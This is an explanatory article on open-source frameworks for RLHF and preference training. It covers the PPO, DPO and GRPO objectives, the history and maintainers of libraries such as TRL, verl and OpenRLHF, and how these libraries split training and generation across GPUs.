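# Open-source frameworks for RLHF and preference training

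## What does a preference-training framework have to do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. It is part of post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining on large amounts of text. A pretrained model only continues the text it receives. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), such a model may follow a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Post-training teaches the model to answer, and then shifts its answers toward those that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct.

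Open-source frameworks supply the software for preference training. The best known include OpenRLHF, Hugging Face's TRL, NVIDIA's NeMo RL, and verl, which began at ByteDance. A framework has to load several large models, generate text with one, score the text, compute gradients, and keep every copy of the weights up to date, often across many GPUs.

### Examples, preferences and rewards

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. This trains the model to predict good responses to prompts token by token, using the same loss as in pretraining. The software masks the prompt tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers rather than imitate users' questions.

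A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label marking which response is better. The label may come from a person or another language model. These comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

A reward model is trained on these pairs to score responses. It is typically a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number $R(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that the preferred response $y_w$ beats the rejected response $y_l$ is $\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A score difference of 2 therefore means a probability of about 88 percent. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It depends only on score differences, so the absolute level of the scores has no meaning.

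A verifiable reward needs no learned model. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the known answer. For a programming task, it runs unit tests on the code. The reward is commonly 1 for success and 0 for failure, though some setups give partial credit for the share of tests that pass.

### Three objectives

PPO and DPO start from the same goal, and GRPO keeps its two ingredients, reward and restraint:

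$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over next tokens. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is taken over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and because without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring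 answers.

**PPO** (proximal policy optimization) treats every token as a separate action. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write the reward at token $t$ as

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}R(x,y) & \text{if } t=|y|\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $|y|$ the number of tokens. Each token thus carries its own share of the KL penalty, while the score for the whole response arrives only at the last one. A second network, the value model $V$, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage $A_t=G_t-V(x,y_{<t})$ is the difference between the reward $G_t$ that actually followed, from token $t$ to the end, and that estimate. (Most implementations use a smoothed version, generalized advantage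 estimation.) The policy then minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{PPO}}=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\right),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The old policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version of the policy that generated the response, and $\mathrm{clip}$ limits the ratio $\rho_t$ to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage has risen in probability from 0.10 to 0.13. The ratio is 1.3, above the limit of 1.2, so the token contributes no further gradient. If its advantage were negative, the gradient would still push the probability back down. A separate squared-error loss trains the value model to predict $G_t$.

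**DPO** (direct preference optimization) avoids both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the shared goal has an exact solution, a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving that formula for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy:

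$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs in the dataset. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, which code computes as a sum of logarithms. The gradient raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and it gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. When the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693. A first loss far from that figure is a sign that something is wrong.

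**GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio and removes the value model. *DeepSeekMath* gives two grounds for this. A value model is usually about as large as the policy, which costs memory and computation, and it is hard to learn an accurate value for every token when only the last one receives a score. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. If $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, its advantage is

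$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

and every token in the response receives this same number. Take four responses to a mathematics problem, of which only the first is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response has an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, about 1.73, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433$, about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the first response more likely and those of the other three less likely. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the group would carry no signal from the reward.

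The full loss averages the clipped term over the tokens of each response and then over the group:

$$L_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G},\qquad L_i=-\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\left[\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\right)-\beta D_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss for response $i$, which has $|y_i|$ tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's ratio for its token $t$. The KL penalty moves from the reward to the loss. Its per-token estimate is $D_{i,t}=q-\log q-1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. *DeepSeekMath* reports that training with 64 responses per question raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

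### The four models

Classic PPO uses four language models. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind verl, calls them the actor (the policy), the critic (the value model), the reference policy and the reward model. The actor and critic are trained, so the GPUs must hold their weights, gradients and optimizer states. The reference and reward models only run forward passes, so they need memory only for their weights. The four models can differ in size. For example, a policy with 7 billion parameters can train alongside a value model and a reward model with 70 billion each.

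| Model | Role | PPO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The model under training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come; also learns | Yes | No | No |
| Reward model | Scores responses | Yes | No | Yes, or a checking program |
| Reference model | Anchors the KL penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless β is 0 |

DPO is the lightest of the three. Its responses never change, so the software can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and store them. GRPO with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty, which Lambert describes as a common setup for reasoning models, needs only the policy model, but it has to generate text throughout the run.

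### One step of online reinforcement learning

Online RL trains a model on responses, called rollouts, that it produces during the run. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) breaks down the loop in TRL's GRPO trainer as of March 2026. One step runs as follows, with the log-probabilities listed as a separate item.

1. **Sample prompts.** The framework draws a batch from the dataset and wraps each prompt in the model's chat template, the pattern of special tokens that separates the user's words from the assistant's.
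2. **Generate.** The policy writes one or more responses to each prompt, token by token, until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.
3. **Score.** A reward model or a checking program assigns each response its reward.
4. **Compute log-probabilities.** The finished responses pass through the policy and the reference model, which yields a log-probability for every token. All the tokens are already known, so one forward pass covers a whole response. In PPO the value model runs at this point too.
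5. **Compute advantages.** PPO subtracts the value estimates from the returns; GRPO normalizes the rewards within each group.
6. **Update.** The software computes the loss, backpropagates and changes the policy's weights, in one gradient step or several.
7. **Send the new weights.** The program that generates text receives the updated policy, and the next step begins.

The last item exists because steps 2 and 6 normally run on different software. A rollout engine, usually vLLM or SGLang, generates the responses. A trainer, usually built on FSDP, DeepSpeed or Megatron, computes gradients and updates the weights. Generation produces each response one token at a time, with another pass over the weights for every token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Training processes all the tokens of a response at once, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU can do arithmetic.

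The best layout therefore differs between training and generation. Sheng and colleagues give the case of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Training may split the model into eight parts, while generation can run faster with four copies, each split in two. Switching between such layouts is slow for large models, since a policy with 70 billion parameters has 140 gigabytes of weights to transfer in every iteration. But slow generation took more than 95 percent of the training time in the PPO runs of Ivison and colleagues, so a specialized engine is worth its complications. One complication is the training–inference mismatch, in which the engine and the trainer assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

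### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy when the current policy produced them, and off-policy when they came from somewhere else, such as an earlier version of the policy, another model or a human writer. Standard DPO trains on a fixed dataset and is off-policy from the start. The theory behind PPO and GRPO assumes on-policy data, but most runs depart from this a little by taking several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, because generation is slow.

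The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for this. At the first gradient step the current and old policies are identical, so the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The ratio changes only on later steps with the same batch. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so clipping never had an effect. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters used four update iterations per batch, while the 405-billion model used only one to keep training stable.

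Ivison and colleagues show that a little staleness can destabilize training. To save time, they raised the number of prompts per generation round from 64 to 512 but kept 64 per gradient step, so the last of the eight minibatches contained text from a policy seven updates old. At first, the stored log-probabilities and value estimates were equally old. Training became severely unstable, which they traced to a value model that could not keep up. Recomputing the log-probabilities and value estimates before each minibatch solved the problem. The run then took 12 hours instead of 60, and the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

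Whether on-policy data are worth generating depends on the task. The same team trained a 13-billion-parameter model on five preference datasets and found that PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average, 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The choice of preference data affected the results more than the choice of algorithm. The comparison between PPO and DPO does not isolate the effect of on-policy data, because PPO also used a separate reward model.

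### What the objective leaves open

A paper on one of these methods states an objective, often in a single line. The library's developers have to decide the rest, including which weights the value model starts from, what reward a response gets when it hits the length limit, whether to rescale rewards, and how to average losses over responses of different lengths. Ivison and colleagues compared their own PPO code with four other open implementations on eight such choices. All five matched on only one, normalizing advantages within a batch.

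Even published formulas can mislead. The appendix to the same paper puts the reference model in the denominator of the clipped ratio, where *DeepSeekMath* and Lambert have the old policy. Code that followed the appendix exactly would measure each update against the start of the run and stop learning from any token whose probability had already moved far enough from its starting value. There is a smaller ambiguity in the GRPO advantage, where *DeepSeekMath* writes "std" without saying which standard deviation. The sample version, which divides by $G-1$ and is the default in PyTorch, is 0.5 for the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, which gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. The population version, which divides by $G$, gives 1.73 and −0.58, and neither version produces an error message.

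Most users inherit these decisions without seeing them. By March 2026, TRL implemented more than 75 post-training methods, and other popular tools, such as Unsloth and Axolotl, had built directly on its trainers. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that a changed default in TRL immediately affects those projects and causes an incident for people who may never have opened the library's code.

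## How did the open libraries develop, and who maintains them now?

TRL began as Leandro von Werra's personal repository. Hugging Face dates the first commit to before March 2020, and *Implementing RLHF*, an early Weights & Biases tutorial, still links to the code under his account name. The name stood for Transformer Reinforcement Learning, and the library originally used PPO. The dominant method has changed twice since then, and the software had to change each time.

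### Libraries built for PPO

TRL's first successors tried to make PPO work on larger models. The research group CarperAI presented trlX in *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X* and credited von Werra's library as the inspiration. trlX used Accelerate, Hugging Face's tool for running a training script on several GPUs, for models of up to 20 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit for larger ones. Castricato (2023), who had led the CarperAI team, put the upper limit at more than 70 billion parameters. Users supplied either a reward function or a fixed set of responses with rewards attached. For the fixed set, trlX offered implicit language Q-learning, which trains without generating text.

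Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat (2023) covered the whole pipeline, from supervised fine-tuning through reward modelling to PPO. OpenRLHF was first released in July 2023. Griggs and Moritz (2025), in *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs*, count it among the earliest popular RLHF libraries and single out its support for reward models. They were developing their own library and wrote for Anyscale, the company behind Ray, which coordinates programs across a cluster. NVIDIA released NeMo-Aligner and used it to train the Instruct and Reward versions of its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4.

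ByteDance's verl followed in November 2024 as the open version of the HybridFlow system. Its README lists NeMo-Aligner, DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF as influences on its design. The library added flexibility by letting researchers write an algorithm such as PPO in a few lines of central code and choose separately which GPUs each model would occupy.

### DPO removes generation, and verifiable rewards bring it back

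By the time verl appeared, DPO had made much of this machinery optional. A DPO trainer has no generation step, so its code is more like supervised fine-tuning code than PPO code. TRL added trainers for DPO and related methods, including KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. General fine-tuning tools could now offer preference training too. According to a comparison Hugging Face published in March 2026, Meta's torchtune supports DPO, and LLaMA-Factory gets DPO, KTO and ORPO, another related method, from TRL.

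GRPO brought generation back, though slowly at first. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024. Pan (2026) traced the commit histories of seven frameworks in *From RL Papers to Framework Code* and dates the first GRPO implementation in any of them to 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO famous, that same month. New frameworks then arrived quickly. Griggs and Moritz date the first releases of AReaL to February 2025, NeMo RL to March, ROLL to May, and SkyRL and slime to June.

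These libraries needed a rollout engine again, but often neither a value model nor a reward model. Hugging Face uses the reward model as an example of how quickly a design can become outdated. It seemed essential under PPO but was unnecessary under DPO. Methods with verifiable rewards need a reward again, but it doesn't have to come from a model. A programmer who had built a library around the PPO reward model would have had to rethink the design twice.

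Libraries also had to support new tasks. Earlier ones scored each response as soon as the model had finished it. An agent that browses the web or repairs a program acts, sees the result and acts again, so the library also has to run an environment. Griggs and Moritz found in September 2025 that TRL had no native support for arbitrary environments, a gap that prompted the development of verifiers, a library built on TRL. By March 2026, TRL's own GRPO trainer accepted custom environments.

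The libraries of 2025 put their effort in different places:

- **AReaL**, from Ant Group, runs generation and training at the same time. It can interrupt a response midway, and it modifies PPO to cope with data from older weights.
- **slime**, from Z.ai and Tsinghua University, standardizes on Megatron for training and SGLang for generation. This keeps the code simple, and users can still write their own procedures for generating data.
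- **ROLL**, from Alibaba, has a large set of configurable interfaces, intended for single researchers as well as large laboratories.
- **SkyRL**, from the University of California, Berkeley, concentrates on agents that act over many turns.
- **PRIME-RL**, from the company Prime Intellect, trains asynchronously and ties its agent tasks to the company's own Environments Hub.
- **open-instruct** is the post-training code of the Allen Institute for AI.

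Meta's torchforge came last, in October 2025. PyTorch's *Introducing torchforge* (2025) said researchers would be able to write a training loop almost as pseudocode while the library handled crashed processes, load balancing and weight transfer. Torchforge combined existing parts: Monarch for coordination, torchtitan for training and vLLM for generation.

PPO became less central. In September 2025 Griggs and Moritz listed supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO for NeMo RL, but not PPO. Pan's October 2026 catalogue includes PPO for six of seven frameworks, including NeMo RL, but not for TRL, which began with PPO.

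### TRL v1.0

Hugging Face released TRL v1.0 on 31 March 2026. Its main new feature was an explicit promise about which parts users could rely on. The stable part contains trainers for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, DPO, GRPO and RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others. These trainers follow semantic versioning, so a change that breaks existing code requires a new major version number. The promise doesn't cover the `trl.experimental` module.

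Hugging Face attributes the split to how fast the field changes. If TRL left out immature methods, it would be irrelevant within months, and if it put all of them in the stable part, every one that failed would break somebody's project. A method moves to the stable part when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. KTO was among the next candidates in March. According to Pan, TRL had also removed its experimental trainers for three recent methods, GFPO, DPPO and PAPO, by October 2026.

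TRL duplicates code across its trainers, whereas programmers commonly try to write shared logic once. Its DPO and KTO trainers are independent, each with its own code for assembling batches, though both methods learn from fixed datasets and a conventional design would give them a common parent class. Large parts of the RLOO and GRPO trainers are the same almost line for line. The maintainers had tried a more general design with the "Judge" class, which was meant to unify different ways of evaluating responses. Hardly anyone used it, and it remains in the library mostly as a leftover.

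Duplicating code across trainers suits a field in which nobody knows what next year's methods will have in common, and it lets a developer change one trainer without accidentally altering another. But a developer who fixes an error in one copy has to remember to fix the others. Hugging Face's maintainers therefore try to keep the copies as similar as possible, so that any difference is easy to see.

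TRL's maintainers promised stability after Unsloth and Axolotl, with thousands of users between them, had already come to depend on it. They write that TRL was already a library before they realized it. According to Pan, the reinforcement learning trainers in ms-swift, a fine-tuning toolkit, also build on TRL, ART trains through Unsloth and TRL, and Hugging Face's open-r1 is a recipe that runs on TRL. Other projects build on verl in a similar way, including RAGEN and rLLM, two libraries for training agents.

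### Who maintains the libraries today

Most of the active frameworks belong to a company or research laboratory that also trains models. The commit dates and GitHub star counts come from Pan's survey. Stars are users' bookmarks, and the counts are as of 19 October 2026.

| Library | Backed by | Latest commit in the survey | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | ByteDance | 16 October 2026 | 23,926 |
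| TRL | Hugging Face | 16 October 2026 | 19,551 |
| OpenRLHF | No company | 17 September 2026 | 10,097 |
| slime | Z.ai and Tsinghua University | 17 October 2026 | 8,686 |
| AReaL | Ant Group | 16 October 2026 | 5,843 |
| open-instruct | Allen Institute for AI | 17 October 2026 | 3,901 |
| ROLL | Alibaba | 13 October 2026 | 3,430 |
| SkyRL | University of California, Berkeley | 16 October 2026 | 2,434 |
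| PRIME-RL | Prime Intellect | 19 October 2026 | 2,175 |
| NeMo RL | NVIDIA | 17 October 2026 | 2,074 |

Unlike the other libraries, OpenRLHF has no company maintaining it. In September 2025, Griggs and Moritz counted 79 contributors to it, against 391 for TRL and 351 for verl. A month without a commit is too short a gap to call the project dormant, and it published a release as recently as the end of March. But if a few contributors lose interest, it has fewer others to rely on than its main rivals do.

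Two projects moved to new GitHub organizations in 2026. In January verl moved from the organization of ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, to its own, called verl-project. Its README lists more than 30 companies and universities as adopters or contributors, including ByteDance competitors such as Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI and Baidu. There is little sign that ByteDance has given up control, though the move looks like a step toward shared ownership. The README for verl 0.9.1, which includes news up to August 2026, still ends with a description of ByteDance's Seed team and an invitation to apply for jobs there, and in October Pan still treated ByteDance as the maintainer. In March Hugging Face found the other project, AReaL, under inclusionAI, Ant Group's organization for open models, and by October it had moved to areal-project.

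Alibaba publishes ROLL in bulk releases, whereas most of the other frameworks take in changes through public proposals and reviews. Outsiders can read and modify ROLL's code, but they cannot follow how it was developed. The licence does let them fork it, meaning develop a copy separately. The company RadixArk maintains a fork of another framework, slime, under the name Miles. Miles had 3,165 stars in October, up from 950 in March.

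Foundations play a larger part in the components that the frameworks share. Ray joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, on 22 October 2025, as Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica (2025) announced in *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation*. PyTorch had also accepted vLLM as a foundation project. DeepSpeed belongs to the foundation too, and made six releases in the first quarter of 2026, according to *오픈소스 AI의 미래를 이끌다*, an update on the foundation's projects from PyTorch's Korean user group. Foundation membership gives some protection to frameworks that depend on these components. If Anyscale lost interest in Ray, for example, the maintainers of the eight libraries, out of 16, that Hugging Face found running on it in March 2026 could still turn to the foundation.

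### Libraries that stopped

Other libraries, including trlX, were abandoned. By the end of 2023, Castricato had moved from CarperAI and Stability AI to the research group EleutherAI. The last change to trlX came on 8 January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. In March 2025 the repository had 98 open issues and had not been formally archived, so a newcomer could easily think it was still maintained. In 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, by Liu, Shi and Sun, still listed trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat among the commonly used frameworks.

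NVIDIA closed NeMo-Aligner in a more orderly way. In a notice dated 15 May 2025, two months after NeMo RL's first release, it told users that active maintenance had ended and recommended the new library. It made the old repository read-only six months later, on 19 November. Users still had to move their code to a library with a different design. The closure was part of a wider reorganization in which NVIDIA split its NeMo framework into separate libraries and kept the original repository for speech models.

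torchforge had the shortest life. Its launch announcement warned that the library was experimental and asked anyone planning a production system to get in touch first. By mid-2026 development had paused and the effort had moved into torchtitan, according to SourcePulse's *torchforge*, a third-party summary of the repository. Meta's backing had not been enough to keep it going for a year. Its older sibling torchtune had gone 11 months without a release by March 2026.

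### Downloads and large training runs

For the v1.0 announcement, TRL's maintainers compared usage and listed 3.0 million downloads a month for TRL, 101,600 for verl and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. Hugging Face concludes that TRL operates at a "distinctly different scale". This is true of installations, but downloads are a poor measure of how much training people do with each library.

The figures count downloads from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. An automated test that reinstalls TRL every night adds 30 downloads a month without training a useful model, and people who install a tool built on TRL usually download TRL as well. A lab can prepare one software image and run it on a thousand GPUs for weeks, which adds one download or none. Some users bypass PyPI. For example, verl's README gives instructions for installing the exact version a training recipe needs directly from the source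 repository.

Other entries in the same comparison show the limits of download counts. torchtune had 370,900 downloads a month, more than three times as many as verl, although its last release was almost a year old. The comparison gives no figure for PRIME-RL and omits slime, AReaL and NeMo RL. verl had more GitHub stars than TRL, 20,200 to 17,800. The maintainers also rate TRL as easy to run on a single GPU and verl as very demanding to set up, but they say verl has been tested on a model with 671 billion parameters. Much of the gap in downloads between TRL and verl probably reflects this difference in audience.

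Technical reports give a better view of the largest runs. Pan read those of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, published between January 2025 and June 2026. Five name a public framework:

| Model | Parameters | Framework | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron | 253 billion | NeMo-Aligner | NVIDIA |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | slime | Z.ai |
| Ring-1T | 1 trillion | AReaL | Ant Group |
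| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | NeMo RL | NVIDIA |
| Ling and Ring 2.6 | 1 trillion | AReaL | Ant Group |

Public code can therefore support training at the trillion-parameter scale. But in each of these cases the model's developer also backs the framework, so none is an example of a company adopting a rival's. Seven of the other reports, including those for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, describe in-house systems, and the report on MiniMax-M1 names no system.

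Pan's sample includes only reports that mention reinforcement learning in the title or abstract, so it leaves out Qwen3 and several other large models. It also leaves out models with closed weights, such as ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 and a preview version of Doubao-1.5-pro, both of which ByteDance trained with verl. verl's README also lists an outside user, Mind Lab, which trained an adapter for a trillion-parameter model with GRPO on 64 GPUs.

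Outsiders who download one of these frameworks also get less than its owner has. Wang (2026), in *Opportunities in the Open-Source Agentic RL Landscape*, praises slime's infrastructure for distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, but notes that it comes without data or training recipes. Wang calls verl the best-known framework but finds it hard to use, especially for fully asynchronous training. These are one practitioner's impressions from June 2026, but they fit the pattern in the model reports, where the teams that get the most out of a framework are often the ones that wrote it.

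## How do frameworks divide one reinforcement learning step among GPUs?

A framework first has to fit all the models in GPU memory. Training normally uses mixed precision, in which the GPU computes with 16-bit numbers but the optimizer keeps 32-bit copies of the weights so that small updates are not lost to rounding. *ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter for mixed-precision training with Adam, the usual optimizer. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, the 32-bit copy of the weight takes 4, and Adam's two running averages take 8 in total. A frozen model needs only 2 bytes per parameter, for its weights.

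For PPO with four models of 7 billion parameters each, the sum is:

| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 GB |
| Value model | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | 252 GB |

Four GPUs with 80 GB each could hold these models with 68 GB left over. That memory has to hold the intermediate results that training stores for the backward pass (activations) and the attention data that the rollout engine keeps for earlier tokens (the KV cache). For each token, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters stores two vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of its 32 layers, which takes about half a megabyte. A prompt and response totaling 2,048 tokens need about 1 GB, so 68 GB has room for about 60 such pairs at once, while a PPO batch may contain 1,024.

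Total memory also depends on the method and numerical precision. GRPO with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty needs only the policy's 112 GB. Sheng and colleagues kept gradients in 32 bits in their PPO tests, which adds 2 bytes per trained parameter and would raise the total to 280 GB. Adapters and quantization can greatly reduce the total.

### What each kind of parallelism splits

The simplest way to use several GPUs is data parallelism. Every GPU holds the whole model, processes its own part of the batch and then averages its gradients with the others. This saves time but doesn't reduce the memory each GPU needs. ZeRO, the method from the 2019 paper, removes the duplicated data in three stages. Stage 1 divides the optimizer states among the GPUs, stage 2 also divides the gradients, and stage 3 also divides the weights. For the 7-billion-parameter policy on eight GPUs, memory per GPU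 falls from 112 GB to 38.5 GB with stage 1, 26.3 GB with stage 2 and 14 GB with stage 3. PyTorch's FSDP works like stage 3.

Full sharding adds communication between GPUs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the sequence for one layer. The GPUs first gather the layer's weights from one another, compute with them and discard the parts they do not own. They gather the same weights again for the backward pass, and each GPU then receives its share of the summed gradients.

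Three other techniques split the computation as well as the storage.

| Technique | What it splits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | The matrices inside each layer | GPUs exchange partial results in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | The stack of layers, into consecutive blocks | GPUs wait while the pipeline fills and empties |
| Expert parallelism | The experts of a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens travel to the GPUs that hold their experts |

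A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Using ZeRO alone loses much of this saving because, as Hugging Face points out, every GPU gathers every expert in each pass, whether or not its tokens use them.

Large runs combine several techniques. According to *TorchTitan* (2024), FSDP is often enough for up to 512 GPUs, but beyond that the delay of each exchange between GPUs becomes a problem. Tensor parallelism usually stays within one machine of eight GPUs because it needs the fastest links. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues combined tensor, pipeline and data parallelism on 3,072 GPUs and trained a trillion-parameter model at 52 percent of the hardware's theoretical peak speed (*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, 2021).

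### Why generation needs a different layout

If a model's weights are fully sharded across GPUs, a training pass gathers them once for thousands of tokens. Generation would have to gather them again for every token, because each token needs a new forward pass. With a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, each GPU would receive about 12 GB per token, or 12.5 TB over a 1,024-token response.

In tensor parallelism, each GPU keeps its slice of the weights and exchanges only small intermediate results. But if the slices are too thin, each GPU does too little work between exchanges. Sheng and colleagues split models into eight slices for training on 16 A100 GPUs and varied the number of slices for generation. Compared with eight slices, two cut generation time by 60.3 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model, and four cut it by 36.4 percent for a 13-billion-parameter model. Using even fewer slices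 brought no further gain because each GPU had to hold a larger KV cache.

A framework therefore has to rearrange the policy's weights between training and generation, a step known as resharding or refitting. NVIDIA's *NeMo-RL* (2025) describes how NeMo RL does this when training and generation share the same GPUs. The training processes first gather the full weights, in portions if they do not all fit in memory. They then pass handles to the vLLM generation processes. These handles are references to GPU memory that let another process read the weights without copying them. Each vLLM process then loads only the slice it needs.

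For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, updating the weights in vLLM originally took 692.5 seconds, of which 558 were spent passing the handles. The model has more than 90,000 separate weight tensors, each with its own handle, and the framework sent every handle to every vLLM process. NVIDIA packed the tensors into large buffers, sent each process only its own handles and stopped resending information that never changes. In version 0.3, the update took 47.2 seconds. Gathering and loading the weights at full hardware speed would take a little over 3 seconds.

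### Four designs from 2023 and 2024

Four systems from the PPO period arranged the models on GPUs in different ways. The table describes each system as its paper does, but all four have since changed or been discontinued.

| System | Placement | Training | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | All models on the same GPUs | ZeRO | DeepSpeed's inference code |
| OpenRLHF | Each model on its own GPUs | ZeRO | vLLM on further GPUs |
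| NeMo-Aligner | Policy with reference model; value model with reward model | Megatron | TensorRT-LLM |
| HybridFlow (verl) | Configurable | Megatron, FSDP or ZeRO | vLLM |

DeepSpeed-Chat (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) runs its four models in turn on one set of GPUs. Its Hybrid Engine switches the policy between generation and training. At the start of a step, ZeRO has spread the policy's weights over all the GPUs. The engine gathers them, splits them again for tensor parallelism and reserves memory for the KV cache. After generation, it frees that memory for training. The other models score the responses, and the policy and value model then update under ZeRO. This design needs only one copy of the policy, but each switch moves nearly all its weights, and even a small reward model occupies every GPU while it runs.

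*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu et al., 2024) puts the models on separate GPUs. A test with 7-billion-parameter models on 16 GPUs used four for the policy, four for the value model, two each for the reference and reward models, and four for vLLM, which generates the responses. Ray starts these groups as independent workers. The other twelve GPUs are idle while vLLM generates. The reference, value and reward models then score the responses at the same time. Next, the policy and value model train at the same time, and NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, sends the new weights to vLLM. This layout keeps two copies of the policy in memory, one for training and one for generation. To save GPUs, users can also put the policy with the reference model, and the value model with the reward model.

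NeMo-Aligner (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) normally divides the step between two jobs that exchange requests over a network. One job holds the policy and the reference model. It keeps the reference model's weights in CPU memory and swaps them with the policy's when it needs reference log-probabilities. The other job does the same with the value and reward models. Megatron trains the policy with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. For generation, TensorRT-LLM compiles the policy once at the start of the run and replaces the weights in the compiled program after each update. When memory allows, generation drops pipeline parallelism and uses only tensor parallelism.

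Shen and colleagues measured each part's contribution using a policy and a value model of 70 billion parameters each on 96 H100 GPUs. The full system took 53.7 seconds per step, including 35.8 for generation and 8.5 for training. A step took 6.9 times as long without TensorRT-LLM, 3.9 times as long without the change of layout, 3.2 times as long without the in-place weight update, and 1.5 times as long when the two jobs had to wait for each other's replies.

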